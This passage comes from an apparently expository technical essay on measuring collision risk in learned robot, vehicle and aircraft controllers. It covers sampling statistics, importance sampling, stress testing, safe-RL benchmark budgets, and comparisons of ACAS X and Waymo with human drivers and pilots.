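This is fine for a buyer who wants to use one finished controller. A researcher who wants to know how safe an algorithm's policies usually are has a different problem, because policies from different training runs can have very different collision rates. If $S$ trained policies each complete $m$ test episodes, the variance of their average collision rate is approximately

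$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Sm},$$

where $p$ is the algorithm's average collision rate and $\sigma$ the spread of true rates between training runs. More episodes shrink only the second term. A tester with a million episodes per policy and five policies still has only five observations of what training produces.

Pooling all the episodes hides the variation between policies. If five policies collide 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 times in 1,000 episodes each, pooling them into one sample of 5,000 gives a collision rate of 2%, with an interval from 1.6% to 2.4%. When each policy counts as one observation, the interval runs from zero to about 4.8%, and even that is rough because the data are so uneven. The pooled interval would badly mislead someone about to train a sixth policy. Listing the five results would be less misleading than reporting either interval.

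Even if all five of a study's training runs produce a policy that passes its safety test, up to 45% of future runs could produce one that fails, by the same formula as before with $n=5$. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure, which few research groups can afford for a large network.

### Comparing two controllers

Telling two controllers apart takes more runs than many benchmarks use. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per policy. The standard formula behind this figure allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. With the same error rates, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per controller for collision rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 for 0.1% and 0.2%.

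Using the same starts for both controllers can considerably reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose controller A collides from 5% of starts and controller B from 4%, and both collide from 3.5%, perhaps because nothing could have prevented those collisions. Then only A collides from 1.5% of starts and only B from 0.5%. The shared collisions cancel out of the comparison, which lowers the variance of the difference from $0.0859/n$ with separate starts to $0.0199/n$ with paired starts, so the benchmark needs less than a quarter as many runs.

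When obstacles move at random, the trials being compared should also use the same random numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* does this to find situations where one system fails and another does not. It runs two copies of the simulator from the same random seeds, so both systems face the same disturbances until their behaviour differs, after which the disturbances may differ too. Pairing therefore helps most when the obstacles' motion does not depend on the robot's.

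A tester can also save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, provided that the statistical test permits it. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test of this kind. The tester begins with an evidence score of 1 and, after running both policies once, multiplies the score by

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}).$$

In collision tests, $r$ is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a collision. The factor $\xi$, between 0 and 1, controls how much each result counts, and the method adjusts it using earlier results. If the new policy is no safer than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and stop when it reaches 20.

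With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, the score rises by 50% whenever only the old policy collides and falls by 50% whenever only the new one does. Eight starts in which only the old policy collides, with no start in which only the new one does, would be enough to conclude that the new policy collides less often. If only the old policy collides in 1% of starts, reaching eight takes about 800 starts.

Snyder and colleagues report that sequential tests needed up to 70% fewer runs than fixed-length tests, but only for graded scores such as the share of a task completed. With pass-or-fail results, they needed 25% to 35% fewer runs in simulation and 16% to 25% fewer on real robots. A collision is a pass-or-fail result, so the smaller figures are the better guide. The reductions also depend on the length of the fixed test, which here was 200 simulated or 50 real runs per policy and task. Weighting collisions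 by severity would give a graded score, but it would help little when nearly every run scores zero.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

Plain simulation needs a very large number of runs when collisions are rare. If each run has a small probability $p$ of collision, the relative error of the rate estimated from $n$ runs (its standard error divided by $p$) is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. A relative error of 10% therefore requires $np=100$, or a hundred expected collisions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes ten million runs. With only 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no collision. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that an estimate of zero gives no information about the size of the risk.

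*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, it would take about 280,000 runs to observe 100 failures. For aircraft, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the example of a near-collision probability of one in a billion, which would take billions of simulated encounters to estimate.

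*Importance sampling* deliberately runs the dangerous cases more often and then corrects for having done so. If a start $x$ has probability $q(x)$ in ordinary use and $\tilde q(x)$ in the test, a collision from $x$ counts as $q(x)/\tilde q(x)$ collisions. The average is still correct, because

$$\sum_x \tilde q(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\tilde q(x)}\,c(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,c(x)=p,$$

where $c(x)$ is the collision probability from $x$.

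Suppose one start in a thousand is dangerous, perhaps because a pedestrian is about to step out, and the controller collides from 1% of dangerous starts and never from other starts. Its overall collision rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester draws dangerous starts half the time, 500 times as often as they really occur, and so counts each collision as 1/500 of a collision. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 of them from dangerous starts, the tester expects 100 collisions, which count as 0.2. Dividing by 20,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 500 times as many runs for the same relative error.

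The method gives misleading estimates when the tester has overlooked a way the controller can fail. Suppose the controller also collides from 1 in 100,000 of the starts that the tester considered harmless, which doubles its overall collision rate. The test includes only 10,000 of those starts, so there is a 90% chance that this failure never appears. The tester then reports half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If the failure appears once, it counts as two collisions, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. Although the estimates would average out to the true rate over many repeated tests, almost every individual estimate is wrong. If the tester had left out the starts considered harmless, the failure could never have appeared.

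Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by always drawing some starts from the ordinary distribution. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the ordinary distribution, no collision can have a weight above $1/(1-\alpha)$. Clopper-Pearson bounds no longer apply because weighted outcomes aren't all 0 or 1, so the researchers prove a new bound that uses the largest possible weight and the observed variance.

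For the example above without the overlooked failure, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.087% at 95% confidence, nearly 90 times the estimate. Plain simulation would have given a bound of 0.015% after 20,000 runs without a failure. The formula must include possible failures outside the danger zone, and 10,000 ordinary runs can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03% there. Importance sampling can give a good estimate with few runs, but many more are needed to show that the tester knew where all the danger was.

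Dietrich and colleagues' own results fit this. In a braking test with two cars, collisions were concentrated in a small region at the edge of a supposedly safe set, and importance sampling approached the true rate of 0.845% much faster than plain sampling. In a quadrotor test, the learned danger zone missed some of the failures, and after a million runs importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38%, only slightly better than the 1.43% from plain sampling.

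### Searching for the likeliest failure

If nobody knows where the danger lies, a search can help to find it. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause a collision, as in the attacks described earlier, but it also rewards the adversary for being plausible. It looks for the disturbances $x_0,x_1,\dots$, such as gusts, sensor errors or another driver's movements, that maximise

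$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a collision at the end,}$$

where $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance in state $s_t$. At each step the adversary receives the logarithm of this density. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the highest total belongs to the likeliest path. A run that ends without a collision costs the adversary a penalty that grows with the distance by which it missed, which tells it whether it is getting closer.

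*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. In the other 82, the researchers could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

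Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the adversary distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand plain simulations produced no collision, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under the assumed sensor noise. After 1,000 training episodes, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

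However, the adversary had settled on a single pattern of errors. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous samples so far, produced collisions in only nine of 300 runs, but its errors were more varied and about as likely as those in plain simulation. Avoiding four of the nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, although an earlier reaction might have prevented them. The nine varied collisions may be more useful than hundreds of copies of one to a tester deciding where to oversample, because an importance sampler built around a single pattern would probably miss the others.

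### What the simulator leaves out

More simulated runs provide no evidence about conditions that the simulator cannot produce. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X after a fixed delay. No number of runs could therefore have reproduced the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice of TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X.

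Flight tests of ACAS X also revealed problems that simulation had not resolved. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 279 scripted encounters exposed several performance issues, and a later nine-month trial in ordinary operations led to changes in the alerting logic and tracking software.

A proof also depends on a model. Within that model, it covers every case, including those too rare for any test to sample. If the model is wrong, for example because the robot's brakes are weaker than assumed, the proof doesn't limit the collision rate, which could be 0.001% or 50%. A simulator with the wrong brakes still produces a number, but the results don't show whether it is nearly right or badly wrong. A proof's assumptions are written down, so engineers can measure the brakes, whereas a simulator's assumptions are spread through its code. The most dangerous of these may be something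 its programmers never thought of. However, a simulator can often run the real control software with detailed physics, while a proof may require a much simpler model.

The same inequality limits both. If a share $h$ of real encounters falls outside the model, and the model is accurate for the rest, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{model}}+h.$$

A hard guarantee makes $p_{\text{model}}$ zero, and $n$ collision-free simulations put it below about $3/n$. Suppose that $h$, the fraction of real encounters involving something the model leaves out, is 1 in 10,000. Then neither a proof nor three million collision-free runs can establish a collision rate below 1 in 10,000, and beyond 30,000 runs, $h$ is the larger part of the bound. Reducing $h$ requires a better model, and measuring it requires data from real use, which for cars means many miles of driving.

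## What comparisons with other learning algorithms reveal

Papers on safe RL usually compare a new learning algorithm with older ones. Garg and colleagues suspected that such comparisons might not show how far even the best algorithm falls short. Whether a comparison shows this depends on what the paper reports besides the ranking.

### Constrained RL and the cost budget

In constrained RL, the simulator returns both a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ after each step. The cost is positive if the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by touching an obstacle, and zero otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

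$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

One widely used approach, the Lagrangian method, subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. After each round of training, the algorithm updates this weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\},$$

where $C$ is the average cost per episode in that round and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the cost is over budget, the weight rises and the policy becomes more cautious. If it is under budget, the weight falls and the policy can take more risks. The cost therefore tends to settle near the budget, even if the robot could have managed with less.

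Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed Safety Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Simulated robots have to reach goals, push boxes or press buttons without touching hazards, or run without breaking a speed limit. A navigation episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in contact with a hazard typically adds 1 to a safety penalty called the cost. Researchers often call an algorithm safe if its average cost is below 25 per episode.

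Suppose one policy touches a hazard for 24 steps in every episode. Its average cost is 24, so it passes. Another policy avoids contact in 97 of 100 episodes but gets stuck against a hazard for all 1,000 steps in the other three. Its average cost is 30, so it fails, even though it collides in only 3% of episodes and the first policy collides in all of them. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative budget is natural for something like fuel. It suits collisions less well, because the first collision may already be a disaster.

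The budget also varies between papers. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses budgets of 20, 40 and 80 on Safety Gymnasium tasks, so a policy it counts as safe could exceed the budget in another paper.

### Repeated violations within the budget

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe RL algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels. They trained every algorithm ten times for 500 million steps and used the usual cost limit of 25. The table shows some of their results for Point Goal, in which a small robot travels between goals in an arena with hazards. P3O raises a penalty when the cost is too high, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

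| Algorithm | Reward, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 36.6 | 100.4 | 30.0 | 97.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 64.1 | 23.4 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 73.3 | 24.6 |

On one level 1 task, PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe with a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS counts as unsafe with 25.1, as does PPO with 100.4. PPO ignores cost entirely but passes two other level 1 tasks, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, so passing those tasks is no evidence that a safe RL algorithm works.

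An average can also hide large differences between runs. Milosevic and colleagues count one of their algorithms as meeting the cost limit of 25 on a similar task because its average cost was 23.3 ± 11.4, but some of the individual results were probably well over the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and the other in 36%, but the average excess was about 2.2 for both because the first method's violations were twice as large.

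Final costs also leave out what happened during training, which matters if the robot learns in the real world. *CSPO* (2026) therefore reports how often the average cost exceeds the limit during training and how quickly it recovers. Tomilin and colleagues measure the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\{C(t)-d,\,0\}\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. They calculated this for four of the algorithms. In a task where a humanoid had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the whole budget, although its final cost was only 19.3. FOCOPS never went over, but it barely learned to walk. Its reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

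Even this measure counts only the cost above 25, so an algorithm whose cost stayed at 24 throughout training would have an overshoot of zero, no matter how many hazards the robot touched.

### Setting the budget to zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, so the budget should be zero. Each update of their algorithm aims for a fixed fraction, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves some room to improve the reward. They compared it with ten other algorithms on the harder versions of Safety Gymnasium tasks, also with a zero budget, and reported the share of episodes without a violation. These are some of their results for Point Goal. CPO and C-TRPO switch to pure cost reduction whenever a policy breaks the limit.

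| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO would count as safe under the usual cost limit of 25, but it broke a safety rule in 32% of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. CPO and C-TRPO had fewer violations, but their negative rewards suggest that the robot made no useful progress towards its goals.

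Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit to 15 for four of the older algorithms. In a task where a swimming robot had to obey a speed limit, the share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%. On Car Circle, where a car drives in circles within a boundary, it fell from 99% to 54%, though CPO's average reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 even with every unsafe episode counted as zero. But a benchmark with a limit of 15 would have allowed far more violations than CPO needed to commit.

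Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the limit should be adjusted to the task, because a uniform limit can be too loose to matter on easy tasks and impossible to meet on hard ones. They set limits of 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. When they used 20 for every task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell from 4.8 to 1.8 for pushing and from 9.0 to 2.6 for buttons, and their own algorithm's reward dropped to 1.8 on both tasks. They concluded that the uniform limit made the methods' capabilities "indistinguishable".

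In the pushing task, three of the four methods earned rewards between 1.8 and 1.9, but their costs were 19.8, 20.7 and 28.2, the last of which was far over the limit. The low rewards show that none of these methods could do the task well at that level of safety. Li and colleagues' higher limits make it easier to rank the methods, but they do so by permitting more violations on the tasks where the methods have the most trouble avoiding them. The acceptable number of collisions should depend on the harm they cause.

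### Why a ranking cannot show the remaining shortfall

Suppose policies A and B have collision probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ from the same starts, and the lowest achievable probability is $p^*$. The difference between their excess collision probabilities is

$$(p_A-p^*)-(p_B-p^*)=p_A-p_B.$$

The difference between two algorithms' collision rates doesn't depend on $p^*$, the collision rate of the best possible policy. If A collides in 12% of runs and B in 10%, B is better by 2 percentage points whether $p^*$ is 9.9% or zero, even though B would be nearly optimal at 9.9% and all its collisions would be avoidable at zero.

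Rewards have the same problem. Tomilin and colleagues included PPO to give a rough estimate of the reward available to a policy that ignores safety. Removing the safety constraint can't lower the highest achievable reward, because every safe policy is still allowed. But at level 2 of Point Goal, PPO earned 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the budget. PPO was therefore at least 43 points short of what was achievable. The results reveal this shortfall only because they include FOCOPS and other algorithms that beat PPO.

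The winner of a comparison may also be far from the best achievable result. In a separate test of different settings on a block-pushing task, FOCOPS initially earned a reward of 50 to PPO-Lagrangian's 25. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit on how much one PPO update can change the policy, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81 with a cost of 24.9. The original ranking did not show that such a large improvement was possible.

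For the same reason, a learned policy makes a poor reference solution. Li and colleagues treat PPO-Lagrangian as an "oracle upper bound" because it trains with the true costs, which the other methods in their comparison have to infer. This is a sensible way to measure what a method loses by inferring the costs, but PPO-Lagrangian may itself be far from optimal, so the comparison doesn't measure how far a method is from the best possible policy.

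Algorithms in the same benchmark often share weaknesses, and comparing them with one another cannot measure the effect of those weaknesses. Wagner and colleagues gave every algorithm the same sensors, 20 million training steps and a policy network of the same size, and most of the algorithms learn by similar methods. None came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to problems common to all of the algorithms, such as rare cost signals and noisy estimates of which changes would improve the policy.

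### When absolute counts are enough

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that Wagner and colleagues discovered the shortfall without any formal method. They set a target of zero, chose hard tasks and counted violations, and every algorithm missed the target. This is a good reply, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. If $p_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest collision probability among the policies tested, then the excess of any policy $\pi$ satisfies

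$$p_\pi-p_{\text{best}}\ \le\ p_\pi-p^*\ \le\ p_\pi.$$

The lower limit holds because another policy's collision rate is already that much lower, and the upper limit holds because $p^*$ can't be negative. If any violation counts as a collision, PPO-Lagrangian has a collision rate of 53% on Point Goal, and C-TRPO, the safest algorithm, has a rate of 12%. Ignoring sampling error, PPO-Lagrangian's excess is between 41 and 53 percentage points, and C-TRPO's is between 0 and 12. If the safest policy almost never collided, its excess would be small, and a reference solution would add little information.

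On Point Goal, the lowest achievable violation rate, $p^*$, is zero if the robot starts at rest and clear of the hazards. The hazards don't move by themselves, so the robot can avoid every violation by staying where it is. All of C-TRPO's 12% is then excess. Some of it may come from exploration, because Wagner and colleagues measured the rate during training, when the policies still chose actions partly at random.

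This shortcut fails when obstacles move, as some do in Safety Gymnasium's button task. A policy can then miss a target of zero collisions and still be optimal, like the best policy in the hand-worked example. Making the task harder doesn't help, because it can increase both total and unavoidable collisions.

Even with stationary hazards, a violation count measures only a controller's safety, not how well it performs the task. Nobody knows the highest reward a violation-free policy could earn on Point Goal, so it is unclear whether SB-TRPO's reward of 2.4 is good.

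Garg and colleagues were right about rankings of learning algorithms, but their argument is weaker against absolute collision counts. If zero collisions is clearly achievable, counting collisions is enough to show that a controller falls short, without any dynamic programming. A reference solution is still necessary for fast, randomly moving obstacles like those in their study.

### Questions that these comparisons answer well

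Because $p^*$ cancels, researchers can test whether a design choice helps even when the problem is far too large for a reference solution. They can change one part of a learning system, keep everything else the same and measure the difference.

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested whether memory helps a simulated wheeled robot cross an obstacle field using a laser scanner with 720 readings. They gave some policies the last four observations instead of only the latest. When the robot had to pass between two moving walls, the success rate rose from 67% without memory to 82% with a recurrent network. Memory made no significant difference among randomly moving boxes, where the robot could react when a box came close, whereas it had to judge the walls' movement in advance.

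More varied training also helped. Policies trained in five environments succeeded in 43% of runs in new ones, compared with 72% after training in 100 environments and 74% after 250. Adding more environments of the same kind would probably have helped little.

Xu and colleagues also included a conventional planner in their comparison, the dynamic window approach, which chooses among the speeds and turns that the robot can safely reach. Comparison with such a planner can expose weaknesses that the learned policies share. The table compares it with two of those policies in fields of stationary obstacles.

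| Controller | Successful runs | Average length of a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep RL | 65% | 8.0 s |
| Deep RL with a Lagrangian cost penalty | 74% | 16.2 s |
| Dynamic window approach | 43% | 88.6 s |

The deep RL version with the penalty looks much safer when compared only with ordinary deep RL, since its failed runs lasted twice as long. The planner's failed runs lasted more than ten times as long, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that classical planners are still safer. However, a failed run can end in either a collision or a timeout, so the planner may simply have got stuck more often. Separate collision rates would have shown whether it was safer.

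Comparing algorithms is also a practical way to study policies that work from camera images. An image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, which is too many to compute the best possible policy on a grid. Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on images of this size, and then on a short list of measurements that included laser readings. On three navigation tasks, every algorithm earned less reward from images taken by a camera on the robot than from the measurements. On the other five tasks, none of the four learned a useful policy from images.

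Comparing learning algorithms reliably requires many training runs. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval was the average score plus or minus about 90% with two runs per algorithm, and plus or minus 22% with five. Three runs sometimes had similar scores by chance, which gave a narrower interval than 20 runs did. Faster simulation makes the extra runs practical. Tomilin and colleagues ran all their experiments in two weeks on one graphics card, and they estimate that the same experiments would have taken nearly a year in Safety Gymnasium.

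## What comparisons with human drivers and pilots reveal

A proof may limit a controller's collision probability to one in a million, but whether that is low enough depends on how much risk people will accept, which can't be determined from a model of the robot. Human performance can serve as a standard because society already lives with its risks. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*). In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) said that people had expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands. Human records also come from real roads, so they include the effects of glare, worn tyres and drunk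 drivers, which a model may leave out.

People are far from perfect drivers and pilots, so a controller can have fewer collisions than they do and still have many that were avoidable. The lowest achievable collision probability cancels out of the comparison, as it does when two learning algorithms are compared.

### A drone race against human champions

In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in Nature that their deep RL policy, Swift, had raced a small drone against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost ten races, eight of them because it hit a gate or the other drone.

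Those eight collisions alone amount to 32% of the races, and with so few races the true share could be from 15% to 54%. Winning on lap time shows that a policy can fly fast close to obstacles, but it is poor evidence of safety. In a race, a crash is no worse than finishing second, so a pilot who crashes often can still be champion. Human racers also risk crashing to gain speed, which makes them a weak safety standard for a drone that delivers parcels over a busy street, for example.

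### Aircraft: measuring risk against flying without the system

Collisions between airliners are too rare to count in this way. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, jet transports have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, and they fly a little over 75 million hours a year. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a new system is no worse would take nearly two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

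Engineers therefore simulate encounters and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. These are at least ten times as common as actual collisions, and they are easier to simulate because the simulator doesn't need the shape of each aircraft.

The simulated encounters come from an *encounter model*, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. For the models behind ACAS X, researchers collected nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters and fitted probability distributions to them. The distributions have to preserve the relationships between variables. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that sampled altitude and speed independently would produce encounters that never happen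 in real airspace.

Such a model typically has two parts. One samples the starting situation, and the other repeatedly samples what each aircraft does next, based on what it is doing now. If air traffic controllers are directing both aircraft, the model generates the two paths together, because a controller's instructions to one pilot often depend on the other aircraft. If both pilots are flying by sight without a controller, it generates the paths independently.

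The *risk ratio* compares simulations with and without the collision avoidance system:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

The denominator of the risk ratio is a kind of human baseline, because it assumes that aircraft fly as the radar data suggest real pilots would. TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 (0.016) if both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

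The second figure depends heavily on whether pilots follow the advice. If they ignored it in 5% of encounters and faced the same risk in those as without TCAS, the ratio would rise to $0.95\times0.016+0.05\times1\approx0.065$, about four times as high. A system can also achieve a low ratio by sounding constant alarms, which would tire pilots and erode their trust. Testers therefore count alerts in harmless encounters, advice that reverses direction, and advice that makes the aircraft cross each other's altitude.

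### How aircraft systems choose their advice

Neither TCAS nor ACAS X learned its decisions through deep RL. TCAS follows expert-written rules. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their current velocity. If they would come too close, it compares a climb with a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

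ACAS X uses dynamic programming. Its designers worked backwards from the moment of collision to calculate a table of the expected penalty for each available piece of advice in each state. For vertical advice, the state has five variables: the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Using that time instead of the horizontal positions and speeds, which vertical advice can't change, keeps the table small enough to compute.

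The table resembles the reference solution for a collision benchmark, but it minimises a different quantity. Collisions carry a large penalty, and alerts and reversals carry smaller ones, so the designers chose how much extra risk to accept in exchange for fewer alarms. In some states the best advice is to do nothing even though a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

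The complete ACAS X system is also suboptimal, even in its own model. Sensors don't measure the state exactly, so the system averages the table's values over the states the aircraft might be in. If several aircraft are close, it looks up each one separately and chooses the advice with the best worst-case result among them. This is practical, but like any pairwise method, it can miss dangers that arise only from the combination of aircraft.

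Some researchers have tried deep RL for collision avoidance because it doesn't require a grid of states. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the results as "often brittle" and says they need careful tuning to be safe. In the compressed versions of ACAS X, a small neural network instead approximates the table that dynamic programming produced.

Formal verification can prove, for example, that such a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below. But this proof covers only the advice. Showing that following the advice prevents a collision requires a further proof about the two aircraft's motion, because the outcome also depends on how the pilot responds and what the other aircraft does.

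Regulators combine simulation, stress tests and formal verification with flight tests, which can reveal wrong assumptions in the other three. Flight tests can't measure collision risk, because the crews fly only a few scripted encounters and keep a safe distance. Once a system is in service, it broadcasts every manoeuvre it recommends, and organisations such as the US Federal Aviation Administration collect these messages to look for problems.

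Even this process leaves some risks that the system cannot address. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., even though TCAS performed as intended. It was the first mid-air collision involving a jet transport anywhere in the world in nine years. The accident strengthened the case for a version of ACAS X for helicopters, but improving the risk ratio for airliners alone would not have shown the need for one.

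### Waymo's record against human drivers

Road crashes are common enough to count directly. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues, including a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles that divided crashes into 11 types.

The researchers take Waymo's crashes from federally required reports, and human crashes from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For both groups, they count the vehicles involved in crashes and divide by miles driven. Counting crashes instead would make humans look better. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

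By this measure, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Even with doubtful cases included, only 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers,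 but that figure is based on two crashes.

### Which humans, and which crashes?

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't call the police even when someone is hurt. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Even without this adjustment, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

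The choice of area makes more difference. For San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Under-reporting explains only part of this fivefold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense, risky streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a car that drives mainly downtown should be compared with people who do the same. But a reader who sees only "90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco" can't tell how much of that figure depends on the weighting.

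Both human averages include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that this compares automated vehicles with how people actually drive, not with how well they could, and that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. An insurance study adds a stricter comparison, with people driving newer cars, though these drivers may still be drunk. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall human average and 90% fewer than people in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

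Robotaxis also often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had no occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much this matters for the more serious crashes of several companies' driverless vehicles. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes by human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong argument that empty cars don't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

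### What the crash types show

The overall reduction hides large differences between types of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
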